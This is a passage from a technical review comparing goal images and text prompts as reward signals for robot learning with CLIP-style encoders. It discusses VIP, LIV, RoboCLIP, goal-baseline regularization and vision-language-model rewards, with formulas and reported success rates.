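For Franka Kitchen, Sontakke and colleagues switched from text to video targets. They argue that text rewards need an environment that looks enough like the model's training data, and this kitchen looked too different from S3D's. Fine-tuning a large model would be expensive, so they recorded one remote-controlled demonstration of each task in the same kitchen. With these videos as targets, the robot learned to move the kettle, slide one cabinet open and swing another open on its hinge. The GAIL and AIRL agents generally never touched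 the objects.

This fits the argument about a shared encoder well. S3D presumably couldn't match the odd-looking kitchen to words, but two videos of the kitchen look odd in the same way. These tests don't compare text and video as targets, though, because the text tests took place in MetaWorld and the same-scene video tests in the kitchen. A video also shows the route to the goal, which a still image doesn't. And for every task, Sontakke and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best version of the policy, but a real robot wouldn't have that reward.

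They also tried ordinary CLIP, comparing the last frame of each episode with a text prompt, but this gave no useful signal. They attribute this to the lack of information about movement in a still image. They didn't try CLIP with a goal image, so the test can't show whether that explanation is right or the text was at fault.

### VIP: making distance mean time

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) trains an encoder so that the distance to a goal image shrinks steadily as a task proceeds, which CLIP's training gives no reason to expect. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) used about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos from around the world. The training needs no captions or robot data.

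It treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and assumes that the person was heading there. A frame $K$ steps before the end should then lie at a distance of

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}$$

from the goal, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.98. That is about 9.1 for a frame ten steps away and 31.8 for a frame fifty steps away, so the distance works like a countdown that runs a little slow at long range. Write $d$ for the straight-line distance between two embeddings, $x_0$ for the first frame of the clip, $g$ for the last, and $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$ for neighbouring frames in between. Training minimises

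$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(x_0,g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(1+\gamma\,d(x_{k+1},g)-d(x_k,g)\big)\Big].$$

The first term pulls the first and last frames of a clip together. The exponent in the second term is zero when one frame's distance to the goal equals one step plus the next frame's discounted distance, as it should in a countdown. The exponent becomes positive when the earlier frame is too close to the goal, so training moves that frame farther from it.

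As in LIV, the reward for a step is the progress it makes, here the distance it removes: $R(x_t,x_{t+1})=d(x_t,g)-d(x_{t+1},g)$.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on twelve Franka Kitchen tasks from three camera positions, using the kind of planner they later used for LIV. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration. With VIP, the planner solved about 30 per cent of the tasks, and 44 per cent when it could search through more sequences. The other encoders, including CLIP, did clearly worse. The strongest of them, R3M and ResNet, often did worse still when the search grew. A larger search is better at finding sequences whose rewards are too high, so this decline suggests that their rewards were misleading, not just noisy.

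CLIP did poorly with the planner despite reaching 91 per cent when ranking frames in the same simulator, for two reasons. First, the planner looked only 12 steps ahead, so it needed a reward that rises along the way, which a ranking test doesn't check. Second, Ma and colleagues used straight-line distance between raw embeddings for every encoder, although Cui and colleagues had found that delta features with cosine similarity worked better for images. CLIP's best image reward therefore remains untested with this planner.

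VIP's advantage as a source of reward doesn't seem to come from better visual features. When policies used the encoders only to process images and learned by imitating demonstrations, R3M reached a success rate of 55.9 per cent, VIP 53.6 and CLIP 44.3. R3M did slightly better than VIP here, though it was far worse as a source of reward. Other methods trained on the same Ego4D videos also didn't match VIP's results.

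On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used the step reward to decide which recorded actions deserved copying. Each action got a weight of $\exp(\tau R)$, with $\tau$ setting how much the reward matters, so a step that brought the scene nearer the goal counted for more. They had about twenty demonstrations per task, or ten plus twenty failed attempts for the drawer. These are success rates over ten trials (%):

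| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, plain copying | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Place melon on plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ten trials is a small sample, but the weighting helped VIP on all four tasks. The melon and towel results are encouraging because goal images should capture details like a melon's place on a plate and the shape of a folded towel. The method is also a fairly safe use of the reward, since the robot only imitates actions from its demonstrations and has less opportunity to pursue false rewards.

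### LIV: the same idea with sentences added

LIV combines VIP's objective with CLIP's, so that a sentence's embedding ends up near that of the last frame of a video it describes. Its evidence for image goals consists of curves of the distance to the goal over time. Ma and colleagues found that, before any training on Franka Kitchen data, LIV's distance to a goal image followed progress on Franka Kitchen tasks reasonably well, but its distance to a sentence didn't. In one real video, a robot opened a fridge and closed it again. The goal image showed the fridge closed at the end, while the text goal was an open fridge, and the two distances moved in opposite directions, as expected. CLIP's curves on the same kind of video showed little of this.

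For text goals there are success rates. The planner results below are from MetaWorld, where Ma and colleagues also repeated the test with three rounds of search instead of one (success in %):

| Reward model, with text goals | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| LIV, trained on human videos | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's objective | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on MetaWorld | 55.2 | 57.8 |

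More search made unmodified CLIP perform worse, much as it had for R3M and ResNet with goal images, so misleading rewards can occur with goal images as well as text.

Ma and colleagues gave the planner a random sentence in place of the correct one, a control that more studies could copy. In the kitchen, R3M's success rate rose from 8.8 to 12.1 per cent, so its scores did not depend on the sentence. R3M had been trained to give high scores to large visual changes, and in a kitchen a large visual change is often a door opening. A goal-image reward could also succeed by scoring large changes highly whatever the goal, and a test with a deliberately wrong goal image would reveal this.

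### What a picture specifies by accident

The main objection to goal images is that they specify too much. A photograph of an open microwave also specifies the pose of the arm, the light from the window and a mug on the counter. These details are irrelevant to the task but can affect the distance between image embeddings.

Whether the robot can change the irrelevant detail makes a big difference. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how open the door looks and one for something irrelevant. The robot starts at $(0,0)$ and the goal image is at $(2,3)$, a distance of $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.61$. Opening the door fully moves the robot to $(2,0)$, at a distance of 3, and earns 0.61 under VIP's step reward. If the irrelevant number had matched from the start, opening the door would have earned 2.00.

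If the second number stands for the lighting, the robot can't change it, so the mismatch only makes the reward for opening the door smaller and easier for noise to hide. But if the number stands for the pose of the arm, the robot can move to $(0,3)$ without touching the microwave and get a reward of 1.61, more than twice the reward for opening the door. Moving the mug could be rewarded in the same way. The state where everything matches still scores highest, so a perfect learner would eventually open the door, but a real one may well settle for matching the pose.

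RoboCLIP's kitchen policies show that a visual target can teach a robot irrelevant details. The demonstration for the sliding cabinet used a wide, circular swing, and the trained robot copied it, missed the cabinet on its first swipe and had to readjust. In the demonstration for the hinged cabinet, the wrist twirled, and the robot learned to twirl too. It missed the handle but opened the door by pushing near the hinge. A text prompt would have left the robot free to find a more sensible movement.

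Matching the arm's pose can still be useful. The hand-written reward for Franka Kitchen includes a term for the robot's pose and a bonus for approaching the object, because moving the arm near the handle is usually a step towards opening the door. Ma and colleagues measured how far the arm and the objects were from their poses in the goal image, and planning with VIP reduced both errors fairly consistently. With several of the other encoders, the arm ended up further from its goal pose on average, so copying the pose too closely doesn't explain why those rewards failed.

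### Removing the accidental detail

Delta features handle constant lighting well, because the subtraction removes it. They also help with the arm if it is out of the way in both the start and goal photographs. In the invented example, the goal change is then $(2,0)$. A robot that only moves its arm into the pose changes by $(0,3)$ and gets a cosine of zero. One that opens the door and also moves its arm changes by $(2,3)$ and gets 0.55, which is too low for a robot that opened the door but still clearly above zero. If the arm moved between the two photographs, its movement becomes part of the goal again.

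VIP's step reward also involves a subtraction, but it doesn't have this effect. It subtracts one distance from another, and both distances already include the mismatch in lighting, whereas delta features subtract the embeddings first.

Averaging over several goal images is meant to reduce the effect of details that vary from picture to picture. If each goal embedding consists of the finished task plus independent random clutter, averaging 50 of them shrinks the clutter by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven. That may be why larger samples of internet photographs helped Cui and colleagues. Their scores also became smoother. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues similarly used the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations as the goal. Averaging can't remove what all the pictures have in common, such as an arm that always finishes next to the handle.

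RoboCLIP is a counterexample, because one demonstration video worked better there than several. Sontakke and colleagues suspect that a blend of several successful videos needn't resemble any successful video. Blending can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging cosine scores blends the targets too. If $\hat a$ and $\hat b_k$ are embeddings scaled to length one, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat a\cdot\hat b_k=\hat a\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat b_k\Big),$$

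so Cui and colleagues were in effect also comparing the robot with one blended target. What differs is the material. Photographs of open microwaves agree on the thing that matters, whereas two demonstrations can reach the same goal by different movements, and the average of a swing and a straight pull is neither.

The last remedy is to use several cameras. Cui and colleagues recommend averaging scores across views because their scores changed with the viewpoint and, in their real-world recordings, with how they cropped the frames. VIP's results also depended on the camera. For eight of the twelve kitchen tasks, at least one of the three views gave a reward that correlated strongly with the hand-written one, with an $R^2$ as high as 0.95. This supports using more than one camera, but Ma and colleagues treated each view as a separate task and didn't average them. For a robot with a single camera,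 Cui and colleagues suggest dropping or downweighting goal images that look too unlike the robot's own view.

Words can also correct a visual target. Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". This kept the pushing motion but changed the object, and it gave a better target for closing the drawer than a text prompt alone.

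### Goal-image rewards in 2025 and 2026

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) lists VIP, LIV and RoboCLIP as earlier work, but it still rewards closeness to images of the finished task. These images come from the ends of successful demonstrations already collected to train the robot's policy, so obtaining them takes no extra work. The method uses the policy's own encoder, which, unlike CLIP, has already learned from this robot's cameras and tasks.

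Other recent methods change what the goal image contains. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) specifies the goal with a mask of the target object's pixels, which leaves out the mug and the window. In the simulated experiments, however, the dense reward is computed from the distance between gripper and object, not from the mask. *GORDON* (2026) turns each camera image into a graph of the objects in it. It averages the embeddings of the final graphs from all demonstrations, as VIP did with final frames, and uses the negative distance to that average as the reward. This was not enough near the end of a task, where several states can be close to the goal and still count as failures, so *GORDON* also uses a trained classifier that adds a bonus for real success.

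*GoalLadder* (2025) takes its goal image from the robot's own frames, so nobody has to supply one. A vision-language model compares the frames, and the top-rated one serves as the goal until a better one appears. The reward is again the negative distance to that image, in a space learned from the robot's own observations. Because the goal image is one of the robot's own frames, it matches the scene and the camera, but a bad rating can make the robot pursue the wrong state for a while. *GoalLadder* updates the goal only periodically to limit the effect of such errors.

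These methods no longer rely on the raw distance in a general-purpose encoder. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) suggests that the weak part was the distance rather than the encoder. It trains a small network on top of pretrained image and language features to reproduce hand-written rewards, and finds that modern vision encoders contain enough information to recover them precisely. Its rewards also remain reliable when the user rephrases the prompt. With that much training, a text target can overcome the wording problem that goal images were supposed to avoid, but the training requires hand-written rewards.

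## The case for text prompts

A text prompt takes seconds to write, and nobody has to complete the task and photograph the result, as a goal image can require. One sentence can also cover every acceptable outcome, while a goal image shows only one. These advantages matter only if CLIP can turn the sentence into a usable reward. It has done so for the body poses of a simulated humanoid, but its results in manipulation are inconsistent. The more reliable manipulation methods retrain CLIP, describe the task in stages, or replace CLIP with a generative model.

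### One sentence for many outcomes

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, argue for text prompts using the example of a robot that should go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. If the goal image shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may move away from a blue chair beside a red flower, even though going there would satisfy the request. Adding photographs of chairs and flowers in other colours would reduce the problem, but collecting them takes a lot of work.

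A sentence leaves the colours open, but a CLIP reward doesn't automatically do the same. "The melon is on the plate" is true wherever on the plate the melon lies. For the reward to respect this, every frame that makes the sentence true has to score higher than every frame that makes it false. If $G$ is the set of acceptable frames, the condition is

$$\min_{x\in G} c\big(E_I(x),E_T(\ell)\big)\;>\;\max_{x\notin G} c\big(E_I(x),E_T(\ell)\big).$$

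CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this, and text prompts fell far short of it in the simulated kitchen, at 10 per cent. It is hard for a goal image to meet the same condition when the acceptable frames look very different from one another.

Rocamonde and colleagues, who argue for text prompts, concede that the reward will be misspecified if the prompt omits something the user cares about. They expect this risk to grow as tasks become more complex, and better models won't remove it. Even specifying the exact angle of a microwave door helps only if the encoder can tell 90 degrees from 60.

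### Frozen and retrained CLIP on block tasks

Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested both a frozen version of CLIP and a retrained one, and only the retrained version learned to manipulate objects. Later papers describe the work in two ways, both with some basis. Rocamonde and colleagues describe a fine-tuned image encoder, while *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the work among methods that use similarity scores directly.

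The frozen version used the plain dot product between the image and text embeddings. It worked for balancing a double pendulum, where the policy did slightly better than one trained on the environment's own reward. It failed at pushing one puck close to another, stacking blocks and placing one block to the right of another. The prompts were simple, such as "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block". In one series of images, the score rose as a blue object moved towards a yellow one, as it should, but dipped at the image where they were closest.

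Mahmoudieh and colleagues concluded that CLIP recognises objects well but can't judge how they are arranged. Their second version therefore uses CLIP to find the objects and gets the arrangement from elsewhere:

1. The robot moves its arm at random and records images.
2. The user supplies the names of the objects, such as "red block". Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image responsible for a network's output, finds the pixel where CLIP responds most strongly to each name.
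3. Hand-written rules turn the pixel positions into captions. For "on top of", with $x$ and $y$ as the horizontal and vertical positions of the two objects, the rule is $|x_1-x_2|<\epsilon_1$ and $y_2<y_1<y_2+\epsilon_2$.
4. A model that starts from CLIP's encoders trains on these images and captions with a contrastive loss like CLIP's.
5. During reinforcement learning, the model compares each camera image with the goal sentence and with some wrong sentences. The reward is 1 if the goal sentence matches best and 0 otherwise.

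On all three block and puck tasks, this reward worked as well as one computed from the true object positions. It also matched VICE, which trains a classifier on real goal images. Text therefore worked as well as goal images on these tasks, although neither reward was a zero-shot CLIP reward and the objects moved in a single plane.

The meaning of "on top of" in this system comes from the rule in step 3 and hardly at all from internet captions. Mahmoudieh and colleagues report that training from scratch on the generated captions worked well. Somebody has to write a rule for each spatial relation, and a few relations need an extra camera angle, but nine rules can serve any number of objects, which is much less work than writing a new reward for every task. The rules don't cover whether a door is open or closed, so the method wouldn't have helped with the microwave.

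Text also made new tasks easier to specify. Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained one policy on 18 block arrangements, giving it the CLIP embedding of a sentence describing each one, and tested it on 18 arrangements that involved a blue block it had never seen. The policy earned 22.4 points per episode, one for each time step the blocks were in the right arrangement, compared with 14.8 for a policy that wasn't told the task. Someone would have to build each new arrangement before a goal image could specify it.

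### Humanoid poses from single sentences

The best results for frozen CLIP with text prompts come from Rocamonde and colleagues, who trained a simulated humanoid to take up body poses rather than manipulate objects. The simulator has a built-in reward for standing up, based on the height of the body's centre of mass, but none for the other seven poses.

Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one short sentence for each humanoid pose and used plain cosine similarity as the reward. They trained four times per pose and kept the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time steps.

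| Pose | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100 |
| Lotus position | 100 |
| Standing up | 100 |
| Arms raised | 100 |
| Doing the splits | 100 |
| Hands on hips | 64 |
| Standing on one leg | 0 |
| Arms crossed | 0 |

Success on five of eight tasks is impressive when each reward was specified in a single sentence. The test is also fairer than RoboCLIP's because it selected the policy by CLIP reward, while RoboCLIP used the true reward. Relying on one rater from the research team is a weakness, but kneeling and the splits are easy to recognize.

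The failures are more relevant to a robot arm. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. But hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't detect such small differences. Rewording the prompts and adjusting the training didn't help much. Kneeling changes most of the body's outline, and the internet has plenty of captioned photographs of people doing it. Many manipulation goals probably have more in common with crossed arms, since an action like turning a stove knob changes a small patch of the picture.

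### Realistic rendering and model size

The kneeling result depended heavily on how the simulator looked. With the original colours and camera, the success rate was 36 per cent. More realistic colours for the humanoid and background raised it to 91 per cent. Then replacing the camera that followed the humanoid with a fixed one, angled slightly down, raised it to 100 per cent. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't try the new camera with the old colours, so the effect of the camera alone is unknown.

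A real kitchen looks more like CLIP's training photographs than any simulator does, so the simulated Franka Kitchen, where text prompts did so badly, may have been an unusually hard test for them. Goal images could have a smaller advantage on a real robot, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Model size mattered even more. The success rate for kneeling rose from 0 to 100 per cent with ViT-bigG-14, the largest public CLIP model at the time. The three smaller models were RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14. RN50 is one of OpenAI's original models and had different training data, but the three ViT models came from the same project and were trained on the same image collection. The jump between the two largest is therefore hard to explain by anything except size, though the evidence is limited to one pose and two training runs per model.

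There is some evidence that size helps with manipulation too. In *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text for Multiple Tasks*, Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024) controlled a simulated arm without training a policy. The arm alternates between moving randomly and moving in whichever direction improved the CLIP score. The score compares the change between two consecutive camera images with two opposite sentences, such as "open a door with a door handle" and "close a door with a door handle".

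They also tested the score separately, on randomly chosen pairs of images, by checking whether it favoured the sentence that described the change. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for two frozen CLIP models, with ViT-L/14 the larger (%):

| Task | ViT-B/32: right sentence | ViT-B/32: task success | ViT-L/14: right sentence | ViT-L/14: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
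| Close door | 55 | 96 | 73 | 98 |
| Open door | 63 | 17 | 78 | 21 |
| Close drawer | 50 | 59 | 73 | 66 |
| Open drawer | 49 | 22 | 69 | 49 |

Across all six tasks, including two with a window, the smaller frozen model picked the right sentence 56 per cent of the time and the larger one 73 per cent. Fine-tuning on 100,000 simulator images with known object positions raised the smaller model's accuracy to about 94 per cent and its success rate at opening the door from 17 to 82 per cent.

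The table also shows that a success rate can be misleading. ViT-B/32 was barely better than chance at judging the closing door, yet the arm closed it 96 per cent of the time. The controller had the handle's position and drove the gripper towards it, which will often push a door shut. Success at opening a door or drawer is a better measure of what CLIP contributed.

### Goal-baseline regularization

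Some of the similarity between a camera image and a sentence has nothing to do with the goal. A picture of a humanoid will match "a humanoid robot kneeling" to some degree whatever the humanoid is doing. Rocamonde and colleagues try to reduce this effect with a baseline, a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. In this example, the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

Let $u$, $v$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the camera image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, all scaled to length one. Draw the line $L$ through $b$ and $v$, and let $\mathrm{proj}_L u$ be the point on it closest to $u$. The regularized reward is

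$$R_\alpha(u)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L u+(1-\alpha)\,u-v\big\|^2,$$

where the strength $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At strength 0 the projection drops out. Because $u$ and $v$ have length one,

$$R_0(u)=1-\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2=1-\tfrac12\,(1+1-2\,u\cdot v)=u\cdot v=c(u,v),$$

which is the plain cosine similarity.

To see what other strengths do, write $w=v-b$ for the step from baseline to goal and split the image embedding into $u=b+p\,w+n$. The number $p$ gives the image's position along the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal. The remainder $n$ is at right angles to the line and contains everything else in the picture. Substituting this gives

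$$R_\alpha(u)=1-\tfrac12\Big[(1-p)^2\|w\|^2+(1-\alpha)^2\|n\|^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets penalises distance from the goal along the line, and $\alpha$ has no effect on it. The second penalises everything else. A strength of 0.5 cuts that second penalty to a quarter, 0.9 cuts it to a hundredth, and 1 removes it. The position itself depends on two ordinary cosines:

$$p=\frac12+\frac{c(u,v)-c(u,b)}{\|w\|^2}.$$

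At full strength, then, the reward depends on how much better the image matches the goal sentence than the baseline sentence. Here is an example with invented cosines, in which the two sentences have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, so that $\|w\|^2=0.2$:

| Frame (invented) | Cosine with goal sentence | Cosine with baseline | Position $p$ | $R_0$ | $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, in bright light | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.280 | 0.980 |
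| Kneeling, partly in shadow | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.270 | 0.991 |

The plain cosine similarity is higher for the image of the standing robot, which shows a robot more clearly, but the regularized reward is higher for the image of the kneeling one.

Delta features have a similar purpose, and with text they use the same step $w$ between two sentences. The difference lies in how they treat the image. If $u_0$ is the robot's first frame and $u_t$ a later one, with positions $p_0$ and $p_t$, then the delta score with cosine similarity is

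$$c(u_t-u_0,\,w)=\frac{(p_t-p_0)\,\|w\|}{\|u_t-u_0\|}.$$

The delta score divides progress along the line by the total change in the picture. A door that is open by a crack can therefore get a perfect delta score, as in the earlier example with goal images, while the regularized reward keeps rising as the door opens further. However, delta features compare each episode with its own first frame, so they can cope with a camera or a kitchen that already looks closer to the goal sentence than to the baseline. Goal-baseline regularization doesn't correct for this. Both methods fail if the step between the two sentences doesn't match the visible change, and the kitchen scores for text, which used delta features, suggest that this happens.

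For kneeling, the regularization brought the CLIP reward closer to human labels with every model size, most of all with the small ones. Intermediate strengths generally worked better than 0 or 1. But the humanoid already knelt in every attempt without regularization, so the success rate could not improve.

Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, used it at strength 0.9 to reward a robot arm for picking up a cube. When they varied the strength, the reward followed almost the same pattern over an episode, and only the size of its rises and falls changed. Multiplying the reward by a constant would have a similar effect, so the benefit for manipulation remains doubtful.

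### Text rewards for manipulation in 2026

The most favourable recent result for text prompts with a frozen CLIP model comes from Reward-Zero, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Its forward accuracy was 72 per cent (13 of 18 steps correct), but the sample is tiny, and one of the five tasks involves a walking robot rather than manipulation.

The score rose steadily for opening a drawer, where much of the picture changes, but was noisier for inserting a peg and stacking cubes. The peg is about 7 pixels wide in the 224-by-224 image that CLIP receives. ViT-B/32 divides that image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole peg can fit inside one patch. Rewording the prompt won't fix this, and a goal image would be divided into the same patches. A higher-resolution encoder might help with both prompts and goal images.

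Zhang and colleagues added the score to the hand-written rewards of ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and reported faster learning and higher success rates for both manipulation and locomotion. But the learning curves they identify by task come from ANYmal-C Reach, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target, so the evidence that the reward helps a robot arm learn is weaker than the summary of the results suggests.

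It is also unclear which part of the reward helped. With $\Phi$ for the CLIP score, the formula includes a completion bonus proportional to

$$\sigma(\Phi)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-10\,(\Phi-0.7)\big)},$$

which should switch on as the robot nears the goal. The weights in the score are 0.7 for the sentence and −0.3 for the first frame, so even a perfect match with the sentence and no resemblance at all to the first frame would only bring it to 0.7, where the bonus reaches half its full size. With more ordinary cosines of 0.3 and 0.9, the score is −0.06 and $\sigma$ is about 0.0005. Unless Zhang and colleagues rescaled the score, the bonus was practically always off, and any benefit came from the basic score.

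Ateş and colleagues got a much worse result from a single prompt. Their simulated Fetch arm had to pick up a cube from random starting positions, and its success rate was 0 per cent. The prompt described the final state, and the reward was nearly flat for most of the episode because a gripper far from the cube looks hardly more like the goal when it moves a little closer. A large encoder and realistic rendering, which made kneeling possible, were not enough here. The encoder was PE-Core-bigG-14-448, a CLIP-style model that Meta released in 2025, and the table and cube had realistic colours.

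Their solution was to split the task into three stages with a prompt for each:

- Approach: "a two-finger robot gripper with open jaws centered above a red cube"
- Align: "a robot gripper pinching a red cube between two fingers"
- Grasp: "a robot gripper lifting a red cube between its fingers"

The reward uses only the prompt for the current stage. A fixed rule for switching between prompts produced a success rate of 94 per cent in the main results, though Ateş and colleagues also give it as 84 per cent. A small network that learned when to switch reached about 98 per cent over 1,000 episodes. The single-prompt version had the same training settings, so the stages seem to explain most of the difference.

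The staged version needed more than three sentences, however. The rule switches prompts when the gripper comes within 15 and then 4 centimetres of the cube, using distances from the simulator. The network that replaced the rule learned from it first and also takes the simulator's state as input. Both therefore need measurements that a CLIP reward was supposed to make unnecessary. The robot also had six cameras, a training schedule that began with easy starting positions, and a bonus for real success.

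A goal image might have had the same trouble at the start of the task. It shows the arm's final pose, which could help guide the gripper towards the right area, but Ateş and colleagues tested only text prompts.

Zhou and colleagues examined why raw CLIP rewards work poorly in MetaWorld. In a successful button press they recorded, the similarity to the instruction fluctuated and often fell as the robot got closer. When they compared images from five tasks with the five instructions, the correct pairs had barely higher similarity than the incorrect ones. The image embeddings also grouped by camera angle more than by task. This sensitivity to camera angle would also affect goal images, at least those taken from a different viewpoint, but the weak match between tasks and instructions is specific to text.

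*MARVL* addresses these problems by fine-tuning CLIP on 500 simulator images from several viewpoints and dividing each task into stages, each with its own description. It filters out scores below a threshold based on those from the first 10,000 training steps. In eight MetaWorld tasks, it learned faster and more successfully than LIV and other rewards from vision-language models, and on some tasks it matched or beat the hand-written reward. Removing the fine-tuning consistently gave worse results, while removing the stages only slowed learning.

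This is only partly a success for text prompts, because *MARVL* also uses a picture of the start and a picture of the goal for each stage. It keeps mainly the part of the camera image's embedding that lies along the line between the embeddings of those two pictures. This is the projection from goal-baseline regularization, with the pictures supplying the direction. The final reward compares the result with the text prompt and adds the environment's own success signal. In the main experiments, people collected the goal pictures by hand, which is the effort that text prompts are meant to avoid, although generated pictures also worked.

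### Rewards from generative models

Much recent work keeps the text prompt but replaces CLIP with a generative vision-language model, which takes images and a question and generates a written answer. One common approach is to show the model two camera images and ask which is closer to the goal described in the prompt. The model doesn't have to give a score on an absolute scale, and it can process both images together with the prompt.

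Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, use such answers to train a reward network. If the network gives images $x_i$ and $x_j$ the rewards $r(x_i)$ and $r(x_j)$, it predicts that the model will prefer the first with probability

$$P(x_i\succ x_j)=\frac{\exp r(x_i)}{\exp r(x_i)+\exp r(x_j)},$$

and training adjusts the rewards to fit the model's answers. A second network compares the current camera image with an earlier one and gives 1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 otherwise. The robot's reward combines the two.

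Before training any robots, Chen and colleagues checked how often different models preferred the right image. The table shows this for three MetaWorld tasks, along with the success rates of policies that learned from CLIP and from their method (%):

| Task | CLIP: right image | Gemini-2.0-Flash: right image | CLIP: task success | *VLM-AR3L*: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 56 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
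| Sweep into hole | 47 | 87 | 67 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 7 | 84 | 33 | 100 |

Gemini was far more accurate on all three. CLIP scored 7 per cent on the drawer, well below the 50 or so that guessing would give. This suggests that something else in the picture lowered the similarity to the sentence as the drawer opened, so the reward fell when it should have risen. The success rates average three training runs, and the 33 per cent is consistent with one run succeeding and two failing.

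CLIP's success in the soccer task is harder to explain, because its accuracy there was close to chance. It also succeeded in every run at straightening a rope, with an accuracy of 54 per cent. Chen and colleagues report the best version of each policy, which may make a noisy reward look better than it is. Still, these runs show that CLIP with text prompts sometimes succeeds at manipulation. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that also learns from a generative model's comparisons, also succeeded in every run of the three tasks. For simple manipulation, the improvement over CLIP therefore seems to come from the generative model's answers and not from the second network.

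Generative models don't all perform this well. On the drawer task, GPT-4.1-nano chose the right image 65 per cent of the time, and Gemma-3-12b 50 per cent. Results also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had a small Qwen model describe each frame and compared the description with the goal sentence. This method got 12 of the 18 steps right, one fewer than CLIP, partly because the model described progress that hadn't happened, such as a partly inserted peg when the peg was still lying on the table. When they told it to list only completed actions and gave it a stock phrase for uncertain cases, it used that phrase for every frame and got none right.

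Captioning was also slow, taking about 2 seconds per frame. Chen and colleagues avoid this delay by calling the generative model only to compare sampled pairs of images and using much smaller networks to compute the reward at each step. Those networks need training for every new task, but the user still supplies only a sentence.

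## Why image comparison keeps detail that text comparison loses

A text reward can miss a detail, such as how far a microwave door is open, because the sentence doesn't state it, an encoder leaves it out of the embedding, or both embeddings contain it in forms that cosine similarity can't match. The evidence is strongest for the last of these. CLIP's image embeddings record almost perfectly which of two objects has which colour, yet CLIP can barely distinguish a correct caption from one with the colours swapped. A text prompt can therefore fail where a goal image succeeds. This doesn't show that goal images work well, because CLIP's training never compares two images, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

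### A microwave door at 20 or 90 degrees

Suppose the user wants a microwave door open at 90 degrees and the robot has stopped at 20. The prompt "the microwave is open" is true at both angles, so it gives even a perfect model no basis for scoring 90 degrees higher. The user can fix this by writing "the microwave door is open at a right angle" or by supplying a goal image.

An encoder can also lose the angle. If the image encoder gives both frames the same embedding, then for any target embedding $z$

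$$c\big(E_I(x_{20}),z\big)=c\big(E_I(x_{90}),z\big),$$

and neither a better sentence nor a goal image can separate them. If only the text encoder loses the angle, by giving "slightly open" and "wide open" the same embedding, a goal image still works.

Alternatively, both encoders may keep the angle but store it in different places. In this invented example, the first number of each embedding stands for the kitchen and the microwave, the image encoder uses the second number for the angle, and the text encoder uses the third. The robot's frames are then $(3,0.4,0)$ at 20 degrees and $(3,1.8,0)$ at 90.

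| Target (invented) | Embedding | Cosine with 20° frame | Cosine with 90° frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene goal image at 90° | (3, 1.8, 0) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "The door is wide open" | (2, 0, 1.8) | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| The same sentence, last two numbers exchanged | (2, 1.8, 0) | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both frames have a zero where the sentence's embedding has 1.8, so the angle adds nothing to the match. The 90-degree frame scores lower than the other because its own 1.8 makes its embedding longer without matching anything in the sentence. Swapping the last two numbers in the sentence's embedding ranks the frames correctly.

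In the kitchen study, the CLIP reward detected the turned knobs when the goal was an image of the same scene, but not when it was a text prompt. Both used the same image encoder, so the failure with text must come from the prompt's wording, the text encoder or the matching of text to images.

A same-scene goal image also helps even if the encoder has learned nothing about doors. Any embedding has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a frame identical to the goal image gets the highest possible score, and a frame whose embedding points in a different direction scores lower. The encoder only has to give the two door angles different embeddings. With a sentence as the target, a matching frame isn't guaranteed the highest score, because the sentence's embedding comes from a different encoder. This is probably why ResNet50 and MoCo, which were trained without captions, also did well with same-scene goal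 images. In practice, the arm and other irrelevant details also differ from the goal image, which weakens the guarantee.

### Which object has which colour

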